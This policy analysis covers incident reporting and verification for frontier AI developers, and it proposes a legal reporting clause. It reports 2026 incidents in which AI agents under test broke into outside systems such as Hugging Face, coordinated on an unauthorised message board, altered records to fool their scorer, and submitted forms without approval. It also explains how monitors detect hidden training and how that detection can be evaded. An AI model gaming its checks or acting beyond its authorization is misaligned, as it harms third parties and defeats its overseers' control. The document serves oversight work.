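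A California court can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each failure to report. New York and Illinois raise the limit to $3 million after the first violation. The smallest companies that count as large have $500 million in annual revenue, so for them a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales. An executive who thinks a report could lose the company a big contract might risk the fine. The EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover is much harder to dismiss. Smaller frontier developers face no fine in any of the three states.

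Larger penalties won't be enough if reporting exposes a company to legal risk. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* identifies fear of this exposure as a reason developers hold back information. It suggests protecting companies from liability for taking part in the scheme and punishing those that misreport negligently or on purpose. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That helps, but a regulator can still investigate what the report describes.

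### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, meaning ways to trace an action to the agent behind it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
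6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Legislators could adopt the points on training, near misses and data mainly by changing definitions, but independent investigation would need money and people. None of the four sets of rules requires independent investigation, and the Code leaves the inquiry to the company whose model caused the incident. A monitor could start by investigating any event in which an agent stayed active on someone else's system after its developer tried to stop it, since the developer's account of its controls is least reliable in such cases.

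Victims have the greatest need to trace an agent to its developer. A hospital that finds an intruder in its network may see only an address at a cloud company. If it can't tell that the intruder was an agent, or whose agent it was, it doesn't know whom to contact, and the monitor loses its main check on a developer that doesn't report the incident.

GovAI is right to call the safe harbour a pilot scheme. If it is too generous, a company could excuse months of careless testing with one email. The aviation waiver avoids this by excluding accidents and recent offenders.

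### The case against a wider duty

Companies and their lawyers resist broad reporting duties. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that the 72-hour deadline was among the most contentious points in New York's negotiations.

One worry is that important reports would get lost among trivial ones. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and in one task out of 10,000 an agent tries to break into an outside system and a safeguard blocks it. That is 100 blocked attempts a day, or 36,500 a year, from one company, which is more than any state office could read. But if one in 1,000 of those attempts had got through instead, the company would have about 37 intrusions a year, and eight such companies would have around 290. An office with a few engineers could look at each of those. So a duty can require individual reports of intrusions and a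 periodic count of blocked attempts.

Another objection is that a wide duty puts lawyers in charge. Engineers might stop writing frank messages about odd behaviour if any message could start a 24-hour reporting deadline. This concern has some merit, but the present definitions also need lawyers, because somebody has to decide whether an incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". By contrast, an engineer can tell from the logs whether a model logged in to a computer it had no permission to use.

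More troublingly, the duty may penalise companies that look carefully for incidents. A developer with excellent monitoring will find more incidents than a careless one and will seem more dangerous. Some developers could respond by monitoring less. Publishing raw counts would make this worse, so the risk monitor should ask how much agent activity each company checked and judge its incident count relative to that amount.

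Finally, frequent reports could alarm the public over harmless events. A headline about an AI model applying for American visas sounds worse than what happened. Keeping first reports confidential avoids most of this problem. The public could also be alarmed without a reporting duty, since GovAI points out that people learned of the recent incidents anyway, from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

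### A clause for the incident trigger

The following clause would give a monitor the information the incident trigger requires. It leaves out what paying customers do with a model, which needs a separate rule because developers often can't see customers' computers and reports of criminals' attempts at misuse would swamp the others.

1. A frontier developer shall report every event in which a general-purpose model that it is training, testing or using, or that a contractor is testing for it, takes an unauthorized action on a computer system outside the developer's control. The duty applies from the start of training and whether or not the action causes harm.
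2. An action is unauthorized if the developer had not approved it in advance, or if the model got past an access restriction without the consent of the system's owner. An approval counts only if it names the systems, or the class of systems, and the kinds of action that it covers.
3. The developer shall notify the monitor within 24 hours after any employee or contractor learns facts that give reason to believe that such an event has occurred. The notice shall state when the event began, which model and outside systems it involved, whether the model is still running, what access it still has, and whom the monitor can call at any hour.
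4. Within five days the developer shall send a full account with the relevant logs and transcripts. It shall answer the monitor's questions within one day, send updates every four weeks, and report the cause within 60 days of resolving the event.
5. From the moment the 24 hours begin, the developer shall preserve all logs, transcripts and instructions connected with the event, and a copy of the model version involved, for five years.
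6. Each quarter a senior officer shall sign a statement of how many unauthorized actions the developer's safeguards blocked, how much agent activity the developer checked, and which logs it searched. If the developer found no reportable event, the statement shall confirm this.
7. The monitor shall pass each notice to the national authorities named in this law within one day and shall make sure that the owner of the affected system knows. It may warn other developers without naming the one that reported.
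8. A notice is not an admission of wrongdoing. The monitor shall not fine a developer for an event that it reported truthfully and on time, unless the developer was reckless or had failed to fix the cause of an earlier event.
9. A frontier developer of any size that fails to report, or reports falsely, is liable to a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The clause needs no exception for evaluations, because an agent that attacks a simulated network the developer built hasn't touched anyone else's system. If a set-up mistake lets the agent reach a real company, the developer has to report it, whatever the test's designers intended. Submitting forms on a government website would also have to be reported unless the developer had approved that in advance, while one general approval could cover reading public web pages.

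In Alder's case the notice would be due on day 6, one day after the engineer read the alert, whatever the lawyers thought. The developer might argue that the alert gave no "reason to believe" anything, but that is a much narrower question than whether the event increased the risk of a catastrophe. A company that approved almost everything in advance could still avoid many reports, so the monitor should be able to ask for the list of approvals.

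New York may be able to adopt parts of this without a new statute. The New York State Senate's amendments let the new office consider further reporting requirements, including information after a critical safety incident. The office couldn't rewrite the definition of an incident, but it could plausibly require the fuller follow-up reports and perhaps the quarterly statement. In California, SB 53 gives Cal OES a narrower power to make rules recognising federal reporting standards, so the legislature would have to create any wider duty.

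## What monitors learned from the 2026 incidents, and when

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to several developers acted on outside computer systems without permission, which is the condition for the incident trigger. Under the existing rules, governments often learned of these incidents months later. The dates of each case show how much of that delay a reporting rule could have removed.

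### Who found out first

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. It announced the breach on July 16 and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), had reported it to law enforcement. The intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face concluded that the intruder was an AI agent, but it didn't know whose.

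OpenAI also didn't know at first who was responsible for the breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. On July 19 an internal OpenAI tool flagged unusual activity. On July 20 staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly the next day.

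For five days, therefore, the police and the public knew about the attack but did not know who was responsible. A monitor with the right to question developers could have called all eight or so large American ones on July 16. But OpenAI would probably have answered, honestly, that it had nothing to report. To identify the attacker, the monitor would have had to ask each company to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face.

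Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that the company began on July 23, prompted by OpenAI's announcement. By the next day, staff had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the first break-in in April. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. The account does not mention notifying any government.

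Other cases took longer to come out. The Australian government learned on September 10 of a June 18 incident at the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that Reuters linked OpenAI on September 4 to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. The visa applications that Anthropic's test model submitted, described earlier, also took longer to come out.

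The numbers in parentheses in the table are days since the first day of the event. Where only the month is clear, the count is a range.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | An authority knew | Public knew | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 (9) | Law enforcement by July 16 (5), but not whose agents; EU authorities, date unclear | The attack, July 16 (5); OpenAI's role, July 21 (10) | Victim, then developer |
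| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | July 24 (85–114) | Unclear | July 30 (91–120) | Developer's own review |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | Unclear | September 10 (84) | Unclear | Notice to the government |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | September (93–152) | Confirmation by Google |
| OpenAI's agents and a German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | September 4 (96–126) | News report |
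| Anthropic's model and US visa forms | May and August | Late September (about 110–150) | October 8 (130–160) | October | Developer |

### Most of the delay came before discovery

In the Hugging Face case, the public learned of OpenAI's role after ten days, and for nine of those days OpenAI didn't know of it either. For Anthropic's three breaches, at least 93% of the delay came before discovery. A duty to report can't shorten that part of the delay, because its deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident.

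If California's 15-day deadline had applied to both companies, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4 and Anthropic's on August 8, 14 and 9 days after their public announcements. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made them due on July 23 and July 27. Under the 24-hour clause proposed in the discussion of incident reporting, a monitor would have heard from OpenAI by July 21, the day of its announcement, and from Anthropic by July 25, five days before its announcement. Those five days could matter a great deal if an agent were still active, but Anthropic's earliest breach had already gone unnoticed for about three months.

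Anthropic had the evidence all that time and found it within two days of starting to look, so a duty to search the logs would have helped more than a shorter deadline. If Anthropic had been required to search its second-quarter logs by July 15, it could have found the April breach nine days earlier than it did. If it had been required to search each month's logs by the middle of the next month, it could have found the breach by May 15, ten weeks before it did. The signed statement to the monitor can stay quarterly, but the searches behind it should be more frequent.

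In late July, KQED wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and warned that the others' silence didn't prove they had had none. Meta disclosed a breakout within days, and the incident Google confirmed in September had already happened when KQED published its article.

### Why California received no report

On August 10, the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

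Another reason, according to KQED, is that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. The exclusion applies to deceptive behaviour in a test designed to bring it out, but OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill.

According to Forlini's account, the agents tried to deceive the test's automated scorer by altering records of what they had done, so that it would accept their answers as legitimate. A lawyer could argue that this was a model deceiving its developer to get round its monitoring, which SB 53 covers if the deception also shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could answer that a scorer isn't a safety control and that the risk of catastrophe hadn't changed. Either side could win. But Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, and an office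 that judges whether a threshold has been met before it has the full record should be able to reopen the question.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, questioned compliance beyond the one case, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. Outsiders can't check whether companies are filing incident reports, because the reports are confidential and Cal OES doesn't have to publish its first summary until 2027. If Cal OES has received none, that could mean no incident qualified or companies are ignoring the law.

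OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack, according to GovAI, which gives no date. Under the EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from July 20, the deadline was July 25. If OpenAI met it, the AI Office had a formal account about a month before the detailed reports came out. The notice may also have been voluntary, because the Code doesn't define "serious". OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that doesn't show how extensive the contact was.

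### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

OpenAI asked two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. The summary adds that, apart from any removals the investigators noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

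This was better access than any American monitor can demand. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the models expected to find the answers to their test at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The correction came 36 days after OpenAI's announcement, so a monitor that closed its file after the first notice would have recorded the wrong cause.

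The investigation was narrow. It covered the 18 days from June 26 to July 13 and focused mainly on the last seven. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

The window closed on the last day of the attack, so it left out the following week, when Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer, and OpenAI's own alert finally went off. A regulator would need to study that week to find out why OpenAI did not notice 700 of its agents attacking another firm. The table gives July 20 as the date OpenAI knew, but the only public source for that date is OpenAI itself.

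Forlini writes that the activity leading to the breach began in May, and Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month. If staff saw warning signs in May, OpenAI let its agents continue for at least 41 days before the attack. If it found those signs only later, while searching old logs, its monitoring failed. OpenAI concedes in its own report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response," which fits either version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, called it an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it." He praised the investigators' work but said that it hardly touched on the company's organisational failures.

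OpenAI's report also left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the instructions and how much from the models.

METR's standard for a full investigation is higher than this. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators should establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation makes sense as such a first inquiry, but the researchers worked by invitation, so they had no right to carry out a second one. When Anthropic announced its breaches, it was discussing with METR a wider review that would include every transcript and some access to the models.

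A monitor should keep control of the scope of its investigation. A company can reasonably want outside researchers to leave its security systems alone, since publishing their weak points would help attackers. The monitor should still examine those systems, but put the findings in a confidential annex, as METR did with its private reports to companies earlier in the year.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

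On August 21, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. In the request, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger protections against models that get round a company's internal security.

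Most of the delay in these cases came before discovery, so OpenAI is right to ask for monitoring, but its wording is narrower than the incident trigger. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face and the database that Anthropic's model got into. It would miss an agent that took over a website without touching confidential information, and it would miss the visa applications, which went through a public form. It mentions training and evaluation but not internal use, although a model that staff use every day may have far wider access than one in a test. The sentence that Engadget quotes would require developers to watch for incidents but not to tell anyone about them, so California would have to add a duty to report.

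OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, so its motives drew suspicion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an interview with Darren Kimura, a chief executive, who said that large companies like OpenAI may be able to absorb costs that their competitors can't. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." The worry about competitors is fair, but how far it applies depends on whom the new duty binds. If the duty applied only to developers that SB 53 already treats as large, it would add little burden for start-ups. Smaller companies training frontier models might need a cheaper version of the duty rather than an exemption, because their agents can break into a hospital just as easily.

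### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the attack

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have served California better. It would have required developers to get annual outside audits of their safety practices and to keep the ability to shut their models down. Eight members of Congress from California objected that its concerns were "hypothetical." Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

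Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack because the bill had several triggers. The text of the bill suggests he is probably right. It would have required a developer to report a safety incident, even one that injured nobody, to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had happened. The listed kinds of incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, and the attack fits both descriptions.

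SB 1047 also required that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm," which for a cyberattack meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed an existing risk without increasing it. New York's original bill avoided this problem by requiring evidence of an increased risk. It is also unclear whether SB 1047 would have covered the model that led the attack. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and this model was an unreleased prototype whose compute OpenAI hasn't published.

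Even if SB 1047 had applied, it might not have brought the news out sooner. Counting from July 20, the report to the attorney general would have been due on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public statement. The ability to shut a model down would also not have helped a company that didn't know its agents had got out. The bill would have made a large difference if OpenAI's staff had noticed enough in May to believe that their controls had failed, because the report would then have been due by June 3 at the latest, 38 days before the attack. METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate whether staff had noticed that much.

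The bill's supporters put more weight on its audits. Calvin argued that California could have started work on mandatory audits and duties to prevent losses of control, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. An auditor who asked how quickly OpenAI would notice an agent attacking another company might have found the weakness before the agents did. But the auditor might not have asked, because the bill tied the audits to its own requirements, including the developer's written safety protocol, and a protocol could pass without mentioning detection.

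Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the incident. A federal office would suit these cases better than a state one, since they involved a German website, an Australian government portal and the US State Department. But Congress hasn't created one, and SB 53 was the strongest incident law in force in the US that summer.

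### The state's answer, and the prospects for an amendment

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That is true, and sensible for ordinary breaches. The state's AI office has no special reason to hear about criminals stealing a developer's payroll records. But in the Hugging Face case, the developer's own models were the attackers. A legislature can distinguish the two kinds of event by who carried out the attack, without lowering the threshold for ordinary breaches.

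Newsom's office pointed out that the governor had signed SB 53, which it said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." But the Department of Technology's yearly review concerns the definitions that decide which developers and models the law covers. The legislature would have to act separately to change the four kinds of reportable incident.

That decision was unlikely in 2026. OpenAI made its request ten days before the August 31 deadline for passing bills. Mission Local on September 9 and GovAI on September 18 both describe the threshold that Snow applied as still in place, and neither mentions a pending amendment. The new legislature convenes on December 7. A bill that it passes in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor would decide whether to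 sign it.

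## Checking that a report is true and complete

The weakness of any reporting duty is that the company filing the report is usually the only witness. Hugging Face noticed the intruder in July 2026 because it was the victim, but a training run has no victim to notice it, so a developer can hide one by not reporting it.

A monitor has to check that a developer's reports are true, for example that a run declared at 2 × 10^26 operations wasn't really three times as large. It also has to check that they are complete, meaning that the developer has left no run out. This is harder because the monitor is looking for something nobody has mentioned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's compliance, splits the search for undeclared work into accounting for the use of every known AI data centre and making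 sure there are no hidden ones.

### Cloud companies and chip sellers

A cloud company is a convenient independent source for checking a report because it already keeps usage records for billing. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), the provider can see who the customer is, which hardware it rents and for how long, how much power the machines draw, and how much data passes between them. The provider can estimate compute by multiplying chips by hours, and a customer can hardly falsify those figures without falsifying its own bill. Power and network use also help distinguish a large training run from a service that answers questions.

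The provider normally can't see the customer's code or data, so it could confirm that a run had passed 10^26 operations, but not what the model could do or whether it had attacked anyone. Its records also cover only its own customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they miss companies' own data centres and don't add up the work that one customer spreads over several providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that newer training methods make it more feasible to split a run this way because they need less communication between sites, and that the splitting will be hard to detect unless providers share information.

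*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do. The following January, the Commerce Department (2024) proposed a narrower version that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large AI training runs. When the comment period closed that April, Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected a final rule by the end of the year. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposed reporting on AI training.

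Even a final rule would have missed most of the runs discussed here. Its legal basis included a statute on economic emergencies that originate abroad, and it covered only foreign customers, so an American developer renting chips from an American cloud company would never have appeared in the reports. The government's power over foreign customers is also uncertain, because export controls don't clearly cover chips rented through the cloud. The bill described in IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* would let BIS control remote access, but according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), it was still moving through Congress in July. To help a monitor, BIS would also have to make cloud companies report who was using the chips.

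Sales records could show which companies own enough chips for a large run, and the monitor could then demand nil reports from those companies. The records would be easy to collect because few firms sell such chips. But they go out of date when owners resell or rent out their chips, and they don't show what anyone computed.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an operator could prove it had no hidden training run by accounting for a large enough share of its chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The operator would keep a register of all its work, and a data centre trusted by both sides could repeat parts of that work to confirm it was done as described.

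How large a share is enough depends on the reporting threshold. Elm, an invented American developer, owns 150,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. In a year they provide

150,000 × 8,760 ≈ 1.31 billion chip-hours.

A run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes about 347 million chip-hours, or 26% of the total. If inspectors can confirm what more than 74% of the year's chip-hours were used for, they can rule out a hidden run of that size. A run of 10^26 takes only 5%, so they would have to confirm 95%. Broken chips, maintenance and idle time could easily account for the remaining 5%, and Elm would have to prove that too. A low reporting threshold helps with early warning but makes this kind of proof much harder.

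Repeating work also means handing over code and data, which developers guard closely, and somebody has to pay for a trusted cluster.

### Satellite pictures and power meters

Research groups such as Epoch AI use satellite pictures and building permits to estimate a data centre's power capacity without the developer's cooperation. If each of Elm's chips needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site needs 210 megawatts, and a building with that much electrical equipment would be hard to hide.

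The estimate is too rough to check a report. If it were 20% too low, the analysts would miss 30,000 chips, which could perform about 3.8 × 10^26 operations in a year, nearly four times the threshold. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

A power meter on the site's supply would be more informative. During training, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that nobody had published a study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gave a first answer using simulated data centres. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training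 when set to raise a false alarm in 1% of five-minute recordings.

With 288 five-minute periods in a day, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the recordings into a longer test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. They also tried eight ways of disguising training. Only one hid much of it, and in small-scale experiments that method raised the compute needed for training to nearly double or more. Even then, the longer test caught at least 87% of the disguised runs within a day.

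These results come from a simulated data centre, and other machinery can also produce the rhythm that the meter detects. The simulation tested whether the meter could detect secret training at a site that claimed to be answering customers' questions. But Elm, a frontier developer, trains models openly all year, so the monitor would learn nothing new from an alarm unless the meter could also distinguish declared runs from undeclared ones.

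### Readings from the chips themselves

Sensors closer to the chips reveal more. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used a classifier to identify training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. The classifier was 98.2% accurate across nine kinds of chip without access to code or data, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

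The method costs a cloud company almost nothing when it monitors a customer. If the monitored party owns the chips, it also controls the software that reports the readings, so the chips would need protection against tampering. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error, but they expect that both on-chip and off-chip methods will still be possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress.

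*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that doesn't rely on the owner's software. A sensor clamped around one chip's power cable makes a reference recording of the chip doing permitted work, and the monitor then flags anything that looks different. It found all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the reference recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Running some known training as a check exposes only some of these failures.

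Nobody would clamp all 150,000 of Elm's chips. If a hidden run used 100,000 of them, ten clamps on randomly chosen chips would have only about a 1 in 59,000 chance of all missing it. But Elm could see the clamps and move its work to other chips, so inspectors would have to place them without notice while the run was under way. At Kimpson's false-alarm rate, 1,000 clamped chips would also raise about 2,700 false alarms a day, so a sensible monitor would react only when many chips raised an alarm together.

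### Employees who speak up

A whistleblower can expose any of the four triggers without new technology. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

Suppose that 200 people know of a hidden run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

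1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of speaking up to 0.2%, the chance that at least one person does drops to 33%. A legal protection that changes a few people's minds can therefore make a large difference to the monitor.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes who is protected in California. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law to a government agency, and violations now include a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. That group might include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. Covered employees can report to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers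 must also provide an anonymous internal channel and brief their boards every quarter on the reports it receives.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed these protections. One amendment removed contractors, according to a California Assembly analysis. This is a problem because, as LawAI notes, developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators either. An employee who reasonably feared 49 deaths might also be unprotected, because that harm could fall short of the law's definition of catastrophe.

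*California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, in Tech Policy Press, criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and predicts lawsuits over what relief is available. LawAI, however, thinks a worker who sued for retaliation could recover damages. Employees would want to know which reading is correct before risking their careers to report a problem.

The scale trigger has a simpler problem. No American law requires Elm to give notice of a training run, so an engineer who told the state about a secret one would not be reporting a violation. The run alone would not show a danger of more than 50 deaths either. A law requiring notice would also fix this, because California already protects employees who report violations.

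Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* complains that the law relies on staff to report a specific catastrophic risk from a released model because the developer doesn't have to report it before harm occurs. Whistleblowers can help check that a company meets its duty to report, but they are a poor substitute for that duty.

### Auditors, and who pays them

An auditor can inspect the records that a whistleblower can only describe. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them in California from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to another California Assembly analysis. The final law does not include the audit requirement.

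California has since regulated the auditors instead. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 sets up a state registry and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering the audits it covers. From 2029, registered auditors must meet standards of independence and keep their audit records for at least ten years. SB 813 requires a state agency to write rules for "independent verification organizations" that check AI systems against laws and standards. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". But going by these two accounts, neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

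Even with a registry, the developer still pays the auditor. If Elm's auditor reported a hidden run, it would risk losing Elm, and perhaps other developers, as clients. The monitor could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor from the registry, collecting the auditor's fee from Elm and changing auditors every few years. The auditor should send its report to the monitor and Elm on the same day, so that Elm cannot negotiate the wording first.

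The audit's scope matters as much as its fee. The dropped California audit would have tested whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, which an auditor could do without adding up chip-hours. For the scale trigger, the law should require the auditor to compare the total work done on the developer's owned and rented chips with the runs the developer has declared. Even then, a yearly audit might not find an undeclared run until months after it finished.

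### Records that last until somebody asks

Investigators need the evidence to have been kept. AB 1405's ten-year rule covers the auditor's records, not the developer's. For training runs, the most useful record is the scheduler's log, which lists every job with its chips, start time and end time. Developers and cloud companies should keep these logs, along with bills, power readings and a few checkpoints from each large run, for at least five years, the period the EU Code sets for incident documentation.

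A company could still edit its logs before handing them over. To prevent this, it could send the monitor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A common kind takes 32 bytes, so a year's worth would fit in 12 kilobytes, and the fingerprints disclose nothing about the work. They can't stop a company from writing false logs, but those logs would have to agree with its electricity bills and its cloud provider's records.

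### Compulsory demands after the event

An investigator with subpoena power can obtain internal messages and sworn testimony. In mid-October 2026, about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency asked for marketing materials and reportedly planned to seek testimony from top executives. The FTC declined to comment further, so outsiders don't know what it has received.

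The FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law, such as misleading claims about a product, which suits an inquiry into what OpenAI told customers about safety. A secret training run may not mislead any customers, so the FTC would have much weaker grounds for demanding Elm's scheduler logs. Engadget notes that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, which would make a separate monitor useful if the two disagreed.

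At about the same time, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. A lawsuit lets them seek documents and sworn testimony through the court, but that can take years. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for the office to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law. Cal OES also judged that the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable.

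Congress can issue subpoenas too, but it would have to send them to companies to learn about a training run, because the government's chip-licensing files contain nothing about training. Australia is in a harder position because, although its investigators can study the Medicare portal's records, the developer holds the agent's instructions and reasoning.

All of these powers require someone to suspect something first, so they are useful for finding out how an incident happened but poor at finding a run that nobody has mentioned.

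### What silence costs

The table shows how long two companies would take to earn the amount of the largest fines. The smaller has $500 million in annual revenue, the state laws' threshold for a large developer. The other is a hypothetical company with $20 billion.

| Violation | Maximum fine | Company with $500 million | Company with $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliating against a whistleblower, California | $10,000 | 11 minutes | 16 seconds |
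| Failing to report an incident, California | $1 million | 18 hours | 26 minutes |
| Failing again, New York or Illinois | $3 million | 2 days | 79 minutes |
| Ignoring or misleading the AI Office, EU | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 11 days | 11 days |

Late amendments cut California's planned cap from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly analysis also records an exemption for false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is fair for honest mistakes, but it means the state may have to find out what a company's staff believed, which is hard without their messages.

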